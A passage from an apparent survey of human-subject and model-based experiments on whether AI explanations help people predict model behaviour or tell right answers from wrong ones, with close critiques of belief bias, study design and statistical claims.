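This difference accounts for much of the apparent improvement. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57 percent of the questions without explanations and 91 percent with them. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent over all the questions, but only from 84 to 88 percent on the ones it attempted, so the explanations mainly led it to answer more questions. Where volunteers and a language model answered the same questions, they made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected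 from random guessing.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

Hong and Roth wrote their follow-up questions in seven ways, and the volunteers' accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanation.

| How the researchers produced the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
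| Added an "if" that changed a basic assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Had GPT-4 write it | 46% | 47% |
| Had Llama 3.3 write it | 58% | 58% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write it | 56% | 54% |

A researcher who used only the first type of question could report an uplift of 6 points, while one who used only the last would report a loss of 2. When the follow-up changed a basic assumption, people did worse than a coin flip, even with the explanation. With 100 questions of each type, the differences in uplift may be due to chance, but the differences in difficulty are too large to be.

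The lender's model shows why the choice of test inputs matters. The model rejected 15 applicants with high incomes because they had too much debt and no guarantor. A reader learns from the explanation that the model approves people with an income of at least 40 and debt under 10. If the experimenter lowers the applicants' debts to 5, the reader correctly predicts 15 approvals. If the experimenter gives each applicant a guarantor instead, the reader predicts 15 rejections and is wrong every time. Without the explanation, a novice who always answers "reject" would get none right in either test, so the explanation's uplift is 100 points in the first test and zero in the second.

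Altered inputs can also be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's program replaced words in the reviews with related ones, producing phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events." They defend such inputs because the model has to respond to them somehow, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behavior. But a person who cannot predict the model's response to nonsense may still be able to predict its response to ordinary reviews. Balancing the test inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them also makes the test less realistic, because the model's mistakes count for more in the score than they do in normal use.

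Later studies used language models as the readers and tested other kinds of inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) took its altered inputs from data instead of editing inputs artificially, and found that self-explanations helped predict the behavior of every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from models without special training did not improve the readers' predictions.

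Most of the human experiments also used narrow tasks, in which the reader chose between two outputs or estimated one number. These tasks are easy to score, but many people now use AI systems for conversations and long documents, where no single prediction captures what the system will do.

Prediction scores are also harder to interpret when the subject is familiar. Most people expect "funny" to count in a film's favor and an extra bathroom to raise an apartment's price, and the models in these experiments often behaved the same way. When a reader with such expectations predicts correctly after seeing an explanation, we cannot tell from the score alone whether they used the explanation or common sense.

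## Testing people on models that contradict their beliefs

Researchers can find out whether readers used an explanation or common sense by testing them where common sense gives the wrong prediction. These tests are meant to control for belief bias, which psychologists usually study with syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is meant to follow from two premises.

Suppose that all cats are animals and that no animal can fly. It follows that no cat can fly. The argument is also valid if we replace cats with birds, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But people more often call the bird version invalid, as González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. People also make the opposite mistake of accepting an invalid argument for a true conclusion. From "all flowers have petals" and "all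 roses have petals", it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, yet many people think it does.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of an influential 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
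|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Trippas and colleagues analyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no general tendency for people to reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, although these figures seem to show one. Believability mainly changed how willing people were to accept an argument, not how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Tests of explanations need to make the same distinction, because an explanation can lead people to believe more of a model's answers without helping them notice the wrong ones.

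### When knowing the answer is enough

When a model is usually right, people can predict its output by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation. Language models can take the same shortcut when they replace human readers, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

Uplift excludes what people can already do, but it doesn't show how they improved. Highlighted words in a passage might help a reader find the correct answer. If the model also gives that answer, the reader's prediction score rises, even if they learned nothing about when the model goes wrong.

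### A good model and a senseless one

González and colleagues separated the two by testing people on a model that rarely gave the true answer. The models did reading comprehension, answering each question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One was trained to answer correctly and the other to follow a senseless rule, which was to select the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. When asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the senseless model should select "recorded", while the true answer is the 9th century. The good model scored 79 and the senseless one 17 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the true answer.

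The researchers compared two attribution methods. Plain gradients score each word by how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in that word. Integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual text. For each method, the researchers highlighted the ten highest-scoring words for the start of the model's answer and the ten highest-scoring words for its end. The two sets often overlapped.

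The participants were 123 online workers, who gave about 4,300 responses. Some saw highlights based on plain gradients, some saw highlights based on integrated gradients, and some saw no highlights. Their instructions were to guess the model's answer, not the correct one. After each guess they saw the model's answer, so they could learn how it tended to respond.

| Model | Highlights | Matched the model | Gave the true answer |
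|---|---|---|---|
| Good | none | 45% | 46% |
| Good | plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Good | integrated gradients | **84%** | 88% |
| Senseless | none | 16% | 48% |
| Senseless | plain gradients | **69%** | 6% |
| Senseless | integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without highlights, people gave the true answer three times as often as they matched the senseless model's answer. They did not pick up the model's simple rule, although they saw its answer after every question. The two kinds of highlights raised accuracy by 53 and 42 percentage points. Knowing the true answers could not have produced these gains, so people must have learned something about the model from the highlights.

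The gains on the good model are harder to interpret. People who saw integrated gradients gave the true answer slightly more often than they matched the model's answer. The highlights may simply have helped them answer the questions.

The better method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients led by 5 points on the good model, while plain gradients led by 11 on the senseless one, a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients. With integrated gradients highlights, people also gave the true answer more often when the model gave a wrong one. This fits Herman's prediction that evaluation would reward agreement with what users already believe.

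The reversal, however, depends on excluding early responses. Accuracy in the groups with highlights rose after about 15 questions, so González and colleagues dropped each person's first 15 responses, out of about 35. With all responses included, people with plain gradients were more accurate than people with integrated gradients on both the good model (82 versus 71 percent) and the senseless one (64 versus 34 percent). These averages imply that people with integrated gradients matched the senseless model on about 2 percent of the first 15 questions, compared with about 57 percent for people with plain gradients.

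Plain gradients therefore worked better for beginners on both models, and integrated gradients overtook them only on the good model after practice. The advantage of plain gradients on the senseless model is the more reliable result because it appears in both analyses. But each combination of model, passage type and highlighting had only about ten participants, so a few people who were quick or slow to notice the rule could have changed the averages considerably.

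### Passages written to mislead the model

González and colleagues repeated the test with passages containing a distractor sentence, which is designed to fool reading models but not people. The good model's score fell from 79 to 66. If the model chose words from the distractor and a participant gave the true answer, the participant was probably relying on their own reading.

People matched the good model on 49 percent of these questions with plain gradients, 52 percent with integrated gradients, and 38 percent without highlights. They gave the true answer to 60 percent with plain gradients and 35 percent with integrated gradients. Highlights helped much less when the good model was given misleading passages than when it was given ordinary ones. Which method did better again depended on practice. When the researchers counted every response, people matched the model on 57 percent with plain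 gradients and 46 percent with integrated gradients.

### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, 48 people saw the highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. Guessing would be right half the time. Developers make a similar choice when they decide which model to release.

| Models compared | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
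|---|---|---|
| Good and senseless | 89% | 95% |
| Good and middling | 85% | 52% |

Both methods worked when the gap between the models was obvious, and the difference between 89 and 95 percent was not statistically significant. The middling model, a smaller network, scored about 20 points below the good one. Against this model, people using integrated gradients did little better than guessing.

People's beliefs can help them in this task, because they can choose the model whose highlights look like the evidence they would use themselves. A senseless model's highlights rarely do. The middling model's highlights were often in sensible places, so people needed to examine the highlights more closely.

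The participants also described how the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, about half the comments on integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant words, compared with about 15 percent for plain gradients. But those words may have been relevant to the model. González and colleagues do not settle whether integrated gradients were more faithful, and suggest that an engineer who understood neural networks might make better use of them. The 52 percent could therefore reflect a poor explanation or readers who didn't know enough to use a good one.

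### Whether to hide explanations during the test

González and colleagues let people see the highlights while they made their predictions, whereas Hase and Bansal removed explanations from the forward test so that nobody could read the answer off them. González and colleagues object that removing explanations makes the model too hard to learn, because people cannot study enough examples to predict its behavior unaided and so fall back on their beliefs. It also makes the test conditions differ from the training conditions.

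Hase and Bansal partly concede the difficulty. Their participants studied 16 examples and could not look back at them during the test, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. This kept participants from scoring well by relying on their own beliefs about the correct answer, but it couldn't stop them from falling back on those beliefs when they forgot what they had learned.

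Showing the highlights has the opposite weakness. Ten highlighted words can include the answer, even though González and colleagues argue that limiting every method to the same number of words controls how much an explanation reveals. A participant could match the senseless model by selecting a highlighted word, without understanding the model's rule, and would then be unable to match it without the highlights.

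Which design is better depends on how people will use the explanation. A loan officer who sees an explanation with every decision must read it correctly, so the test should show it. An auditor who studies 50 explained decisions and must then predict the model's behavior on other cases should be tested without explanations. Experimenters could also combine the two designs by adding a final set of questions without highlights.

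### Explanations of unfamiliar birds

Another way to reduce the influence of belief is to choose a subject that participants know little about. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE*, which tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 online studies with 50 people each. They used photographs of bird species that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. They also left out the species names so that people could not choose an answer by its label.

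The studies covered four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions of a photograph that support the model's prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of training images. In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Method | Believed the prediction when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Difference |
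|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. As with the syllogisms, people's willingness to accept an answer is separate from their ability to tell good answers from bad. GradCAM and ProtoTree hardly improved that ability.

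Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already thinks. The term fits loosely, because most participants had no prior opinion about the species. They may instead have shown automation bias, a readiness to defer to a machine. The studies also had no group without explanations, so they can't show how much of the belief came from the explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the predictions were unnamed.

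*What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on medical self-diagnosis, found signs of both biases. Participants became more confident in their own diagnosis when an AI system agreed with it but lost little confidence when it disagreed, as confirmation bias predicts. They were also quick to replace their diagnosis with the system's, which suggests automation bias. Researchers can distinguish the two biases only if they record what people think before the AI gives its answer.

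Kim and colleagues also showed participants four possible answers at once, each with its own explanation, to make it harder for them to simply agree with the model. In one version, participants picked the answer they thought the model had chosen. With GradCAM, they were right 69.2 percent of the time when the model was correct, but only 53.6 percent when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4 and 30.0 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. BagNet always chooses the answer with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the reddest heatmap, but the four often looked alike.

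Even with the names hidden, people can still expect a good explanation to look a certain way, such as a heatmap that covers the main object. In studies with everyday pictures, telling participants the true label slightly lowered their accuracy at picking the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led people to favor heatmaps that covered the named object well, even though such coverage is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct.

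Researchers can see more of this influence if they score participants' agreement with the model and agreement with the truth separately, as González and colleagues did. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a bird-recognition study, does the same. It counts a simulation as successful whenever the participant picks the same species as the model, even if both are wrong, and separately reports how often participants identified the bird correctly.

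### What the controls cost in realism

People's beliefs barely help them predict the answers of a senseless model, but nobody would release such a model. Its behavior is also unusually easy to explain, because one crude rule produces almost every answer. An explanation method that exposes this rule may not expose the scattered mistakes of a good model. Middling models are more realistic, since developers do have to reject them, but people's beliefs predict their answers better, which makes them a weaker control for the effect of belief.

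Misleading passages let researchers keep the model that people would use. They are a realistic test if someone may try to deceive the model. But ordinary articles seldom contain sentences written to deceive it, so the results may not apply to everyday use.

Invented domains are the most thorough way to exclude prior knowledge. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, asked people to work out which plants to feed imaginary creatures called shubs. The pack grew or shrank after each choice. At intervals, some participants were also told what choice would have produced a better result, and they did better than those who received no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues argue that everyone is a novice at feeding aliens, so misconceptions cannot affect the result. That may be slightly too strong, because people could still assume that a varied diet is healthy.

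The drawback of an invented domain is that nobody in the experiment resembles a loan officer or a doctor. Kuhl and colleagues urge great caution in applying their conclusions to other uses and audiences. The participants also have no relevant beliefs, whereas in practice the problem is often that people have wrong ones. An explanation that teaches a novice about shubs may fail to persuade a loan officer who is sure that the lender's model checks job history.

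Prior knowledge could also change which explanations work best. In the same alien setting, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people learned more from the smallest change that would have improved the result than from a "plausible" change, meaning one that resembles real data. Participants had no prior experience of a normal shub diet. In lending, where people know what a normal applicant looks like, plausible changes might be more useful.

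Real but difficult subjects, such as bird species, are a compromise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would use bird experts, whose knowledge their design deliberately excludes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also used an image task that untrained people would find hard, and added a group that saw uninformative heatmaps, to control for the possibility that any picture makes people pay more attention. This group was worse at predicting the classifier than people who saw no explanation, so attention alone did not account for the benefit of good explanations.

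Researchers can also choose questions that people can't answer well without the explanation. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* to isolate the effect of an explanation's content. They found that faithfulness mattered for forward simulation, while counterfactual simulation depended more on robustness, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. These tasks leave out the many real situations where people could manage without an explanation and may ignore it.

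### Instructions and time

Clearer instructions make a test only slightly less realistic, and one experiment suggests they can have a large effect. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, gave Italian students an invalid argument that roses are flowers. When asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, only 4 percent of those without training in logic answered correctly. When the question asked whether it "necessarily" followed, 66 percent of a similar group did. Among students who had taken a logic course, the share rose from 10 to 77 percent. Many of these students therefore knew how to reason but had not realized that the original question called for it.

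The new wording may also have made people more inclined to say no, whether or not an argument was valid. Macchi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study, in which long instructions led people to reject more invalid arguments but accept fewer valid ones. Their own test of the new wording used only an invalid argument, so it cannot rule out the same effect. In a later attempt to replicate the earlier study with the same instructions, correct answers to invalid but believable arguments fell from 83 to 56 percent.

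Clear instructions did not solve the problem either. González and colleagues told participants to guess the system's answer, but those without highlights still mostly failed to match the senseless model. They may have understood the task but had no better strategy than answering the question themselves. González and colleagues also recommend removing ambiguous questions, which people interpret to fit their beliefs, but real users will ask such questions.

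In syllogism tests, a ten-second time limit increased belief bias and led people to give fewer logically correct answers. Online workers often hurry even without a limit, so González and colleagues suggest paying for accuracy. Extra time probably matters most for complicated explanations. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, judging by logic took about 3.6 seconds longer than judging by belief on complex syllogisms, but only 1.5 seconds longer on simple ones.

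More time does not reduce every related bias. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The experts followed the system more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but seemed to weaken this confirmation bias, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Pathologists also work under time pressure, so removing it would make the test less realistic.

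### Finding out what people believe first

Researchers can avoid some of these compromises by running a small pilot without explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends this after reanalyzing two earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI help. In one, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most explanations offered little that they could not already work out. A pilot would have revealed this before the study began, and the researchers could then have chosen explanations that supplied what people were missing.

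A pilot can also identify the inputs on which people's expectations disagree with the model. In the lender example, it would show that the loan officer predicts 90 decisions correctly but is wrong about the 10 applicants with guarantors. The experimenter could then report uplift separately for those 10. This keeps the real model, subject and users, but it requires enough cases of disagreement, and a model that usually does what people expect provides few.

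## Testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

In the agreement task with bird photographs, people saw the classifier's answer and judged whether it was right. The correct response depends on the truth, whereas in a prediction task it depends on what the model does. An explanation helps if it leads people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

Someone can be good at predicting a model's decisions but bad at telling which ones are right, or the reverse. A loan officer who has the full rule behind a lender's model can predict its every decision without knowing which borrowers will repay. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People could use the highlights to reject its mistakes, but they would learn nothing about its reasoning.

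Readers who can check the answer themselves don't need the explanation. An officer who knows that a guarantor has just gone bankrupt can reject an approval whatever the explanation contains. Including such readers in a test makes explanations harder to compare. Suppose half the readers can check the answers and judge 90 percent correctly with or without the explanation, while the explanation raises the other half from 50 to 60 percent. The average rises from 70 to 75 percent, which is half the gain among the readers who needed help.

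A comparison of explanations may show no difference between them if everyone can check the answers. *ReTrace* (2025) compared three ways of displaying the text that a model writes before its answer, using questions that were easy to verify. People were right 17 times out of 18 with two of the displays and 16 out of 18 with the third, so there was almost no room for one display to do better.

### Exam questions that few readers could solve

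In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to exclude readers who could check the answers. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high-school graduates online. These participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but few could solve problems at this level.

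The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
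- the answer with a short summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer with a one-sided justification, for which a model called DeepSeek V3 received R1's answer and explained why it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 argued both for and against the answer.

Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to read carefully.

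R1 correctly answered one problem that asked for the value of an integral. The one-sided justification worked through the solution. The two-sided explanation summarized a similar solution, then listed ways it could have gone wrong, such as a sign error that would have led to a different option. Readers had to work out for themselves that R1 had not made that error.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

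false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
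| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Guessing would give 50 percent correct judgments, so people did poorly in every condition. (The accuracy figures are from the appendix. The main text has slightly different ones, which fit the acceptance rates less well.)

False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. People accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers with the one-sided justification, up from 54 percent with the answer alone. But they also accepted many more of the right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The measure also doesn't count right answers that people reject, so someone who accepted one right answer and rejected the other seven answers would have no false trust.

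### How strong the case for two-sided explanations is

In Palod and colleagues' table, every kind of explanation lowered false trust below the level for the answer alone, which contradicts their claim that only the two-sided explanation did. The two-sided explanation lowered it most, by 6.4 percentage points, but the reasoning trace lowered it by almost as much, 5.4 points.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the two-sided explanation, the summary or the full trace than with the answer alone, although the full trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. This contradicts the paper's description of the two-sided explanation as the only condition that did both.

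The paper concludes more broadly that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. An explanation that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. Both seem to have given readers some information, though less than their confident tone might suggest.

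The reasoning trace and the two-sided explanation led to almost the same number of correct judgments but different mistakes. People who read the trace accepted more wrong answers, while people who read the two-sided explanation rejected more right ones. A hospital might prefer rejecting right answers to accepting wrong ones if a wrong dose is worse than a delay.

In absolute numbers, the benefit of the two-sided explanation was small. The percentages imply that the results for this condition and for the answer alone each cover 24 people, or 192 judgments. People accepted 110 answers in each condition, so the two-sided explanation didn't make them more suspicious overall. Of the accepted answers, 65 were right with the two-sided explanation and 58 with the answer alone, a difference of seven.

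The appendix reports significance tests that compare each of the other conditions with the two-sided explanation. People who read both sides judged significantly more answers correctly than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant). They also accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who read the one-sided justification (p = 0.017), but the difference from people who saw the answer alone was not significant (p = 0.156). For false trust, the appendix gives only 95 percent confidence intervals, which overlap heavily. They run from 32 to 50 percent with both sides and from 38 to 57 percent with the answer alone.

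Even the significant results are fragile. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the gain in accuracy over the answer alone was 7.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 17.0. The researchers also ran 12 tests on people's judgments, and neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The experiment justifies testing two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work better than a reasoning trace.

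Earlier experiments cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) give the idea some support. People were less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers when they saw reasons against the answer than when they saw ordinary supporting explanations. The paper proposes showing such reasons when a user's trust is high, because people are then most likely to accept an answer without thinking about it.

Which explanation is best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are rarely mistaken, which would make every explanation look good. If the AI were right 90 times in 100 and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would judge 72 answers correctly with the trace, 66 with both sides and 59 with the answer alone. False trust would be between 7 and 9 percent in every condition, and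 a person who accepted everything would be right 90 times. People would probably accept more answers from a better AI, but an explanation that does well in this experiment still may not be the best one for a reliable system.

### Readers who knew the answer

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

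| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

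People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, as expected of readers who can check the answer themselves. They were still wrong one time in five, so some must have been overconfident. People who thought they might solve the problem did slightly worse than chance with the answer alone, but much better with arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues' claim that two-sided explanations help most when users are not confident of solving a problem holds for people who thought they might solve it. Among those who could not, the reasoning trace gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. The one-sided justification helped this group least, although they needed an explanation most.

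These comparisons rest on few judgments. The paper doesn't report how many, but its percentages imply that people who knew the answer made only about 13 with the two-sided explanation and 35 with the answer alone. One more correct judgment among the 13 would have raised accuracy by 8 points, so the drop from 80 to 62 percent is poor evidence that arguments on both sides confuse people who know the subject.

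The groups who might have solved the problem were larger, with about 90 judgments each. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for their gain runs from 3 to 31 points, and it should be wider because each person made several judgments. This was also the largest gain in the table, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually bigger than the real effect.

### When a helpful explanation goes with worse judgments

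Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of one-sided justifications, 72 percent of two-sided explanations, 64 percent of summaries and 57 percent of reasoning traces. The rate for two-sided explanations differed from each of the others by a statistically significant margin, which makes this the best-supported result in the experiment.

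It is also the opposite of what the question was meant to measure. V3 wrote the justifications after R1 had answered and was given only the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer. R1 produced the trace on the way to its answer. Palod and colleagues warn that even a trace may not faithfully describe the model's computation, but it is more likely to do so than an argument written by a different model. People seem to have been rating how easily they could follow the solution, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

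People accepted 87 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 percent when they called it unhelpful. But their judgments were correct less often when they called the trace helpful (56 percent) than when they called it unhelpful (67 percent). With two-sided explanations, the reverse was true, and people judged correctly 64 percent of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51 percent when they didn't. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, however, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

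*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern with explanations that contained faulty reasoning. The more people agreed with the model's answer and trusted it, the fewer of the errors they noticed. The paper suggests that people's trust mostly reflected whether they agreed with the answer rather than whether the reasoning was sound.

### Wrong answers in a text that readers could see

People sometimes miss mistakes even when they have everything they need to find them. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people questions about short passages and showed each passage beside the AI's answer. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The title was Khagan, though the passage also says he was posthumously declared the founder.

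As in the exam experiment, each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. People accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95 percent) and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48 percent). The passage made right answers easy to confirm but often didn't stop people from accepting plausible wrong ones.

Some participants saw highlighted words chosen by other people or one of two attribution methods, while a control group saw only the answer highlighted. Others read an explanation written by a person or ChatGPT, or a sentence taken from the passage. The researchers told everyone that an AI had produced the answers and explanations, so that people would not favor human work. Each of the two sets of questions also had a group that saw no explanations.

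| Questions with highlights | Correct judgments | Questions with written explanations | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | None | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% | Human explanation | 77% |
| Conservative LRP | 73% | ChatGPT explanation | 68% |
| Human highlights | 72% | Sentence from the passage | 68% |
| Answer only | 72% | | |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with about 15 people in each condition, was too small to detect or rule out modest effects. Still, people with no explanation did about as well as people with the best explanations, which fits the idea that readers who can check an answer gain little from an explanation.

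Integrated gradients produced the highlights that people found least helpful. Readers who saw them took significantly longer than readers who saw human highlights, and had the highest accuracy of any group. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the confusing highlights may have made people check the passage more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

Across the study, people who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The study's design partly explains this, because nearly all the mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which gave more suspicious people an advantage. If the AI had usually been right, the same suspicion might have lowered their scores.

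Pafla and colleagues also propose explanation confirmation bias, which is related to belief bias. People may judge highlights by whether they cover the words they would have chosen themselves. The researchers noticed themselves doing this when they inspected the highlights before the study. Participants rated human highlights above those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right. The bias could explain this if people broadly agree on which words support a right answer, but the result doesn't prove that participants were comparing the highlights with their own choices.

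### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people the sources behind an AI's answer as well as explanations. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system labeled each claim true or false, and participants saw the label with a level of certainty. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the AI's label or do more research.

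One group read an explanation of the label, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the label and certainty.

| What people read | Used the AI's label when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and certainty only | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the label | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In every group, people followed right labels about twice as often as wrong ones, a much larger gap than in the exam experiment. The evidence probably accounts for much of this, since about 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. People without a real explanation opened more of the evidence, and so could make up for not having one.

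*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found no sign that explanations help people catch mistakes. Its participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is not a significant difference.

In the fact-checking study, familiarity with a claim mostly made little difference. For example, among people who read an explanation of the AI's label, those with some prior knowledge of a claim used the label 55 percent of the time, and those with none used it 59 percent. But people who partly knew a claim reported relying more on their own knowledge. Those who knew nothing about it rated explanations of the label more useful than the label alone, which was the only effect of familiarity on ratings of the explanations.

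This seems to conflict with the exam experiment, where people who already knew the answer did far better than everyone else when no explanation was given. The design of the fact-checking study could explain the difference. All participants could read the evidence, so those who didn't know a claim could catch up with those who did. Warren and colleagues had also replaced claims that were too familiar in an early trial, and told participants to treat every claim as new. As a result, participants were confident that they already knew the truth of a claim in only 2.5 percent of cases. Most of those counted as having prior knowledge had only seen the claim, or something like it, before.

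The two studies also measured different things. Palod and colleagues reported how often people at each level of familiarity were right, while Warren and colleagues reported how often people used the AI's label, right or wrong. When half the labels are wrong, an expert who accepts only the right ones and a novice who tosses a coin will both use about half of them. Familiarity could therefore have improved people's judgments without changing the figure Warren and colleagues reported. To find out, researchers would have to report how often people at each level of familiarity accepted right labels and how often they accepted wrong ones.

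## Using language models as the readers

Tests with people are often too small to show which explanations work best, and a language model can provide far more judgments for little money. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a prediction test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7. Each version had 20 predictions, for a total of roughly 490,000, more than 200 times as many as Hase and Bansal got from their students.

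Researchers call this method automated simulatability, and they call the language model that takes the reader's place a simulator.

### Earlier stand-ins

Before researchers used language models this way, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a separate machine-learning program for each kind of explanation (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022). Each program learned from examples that paired what a human participant would see with the right answer. If it then did well on new examples, the explanation contained the information the task required.

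In one task, the program had to predict whether a model's output would rise if a feature increased. Chen and colleagues also gave this task to 80 online workers, 20 for each row of the table. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

| Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
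| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME had by far the best scores with both the programs and people, so trying the methods on the programs first would have identified the right one to test on people. The programs' scores would not have predicted people's scores, because only some of the workers learned to use LIME. The other three rows ranked in the opposite order for programs and people, though none of the differences between those groups of people was statistically significant.

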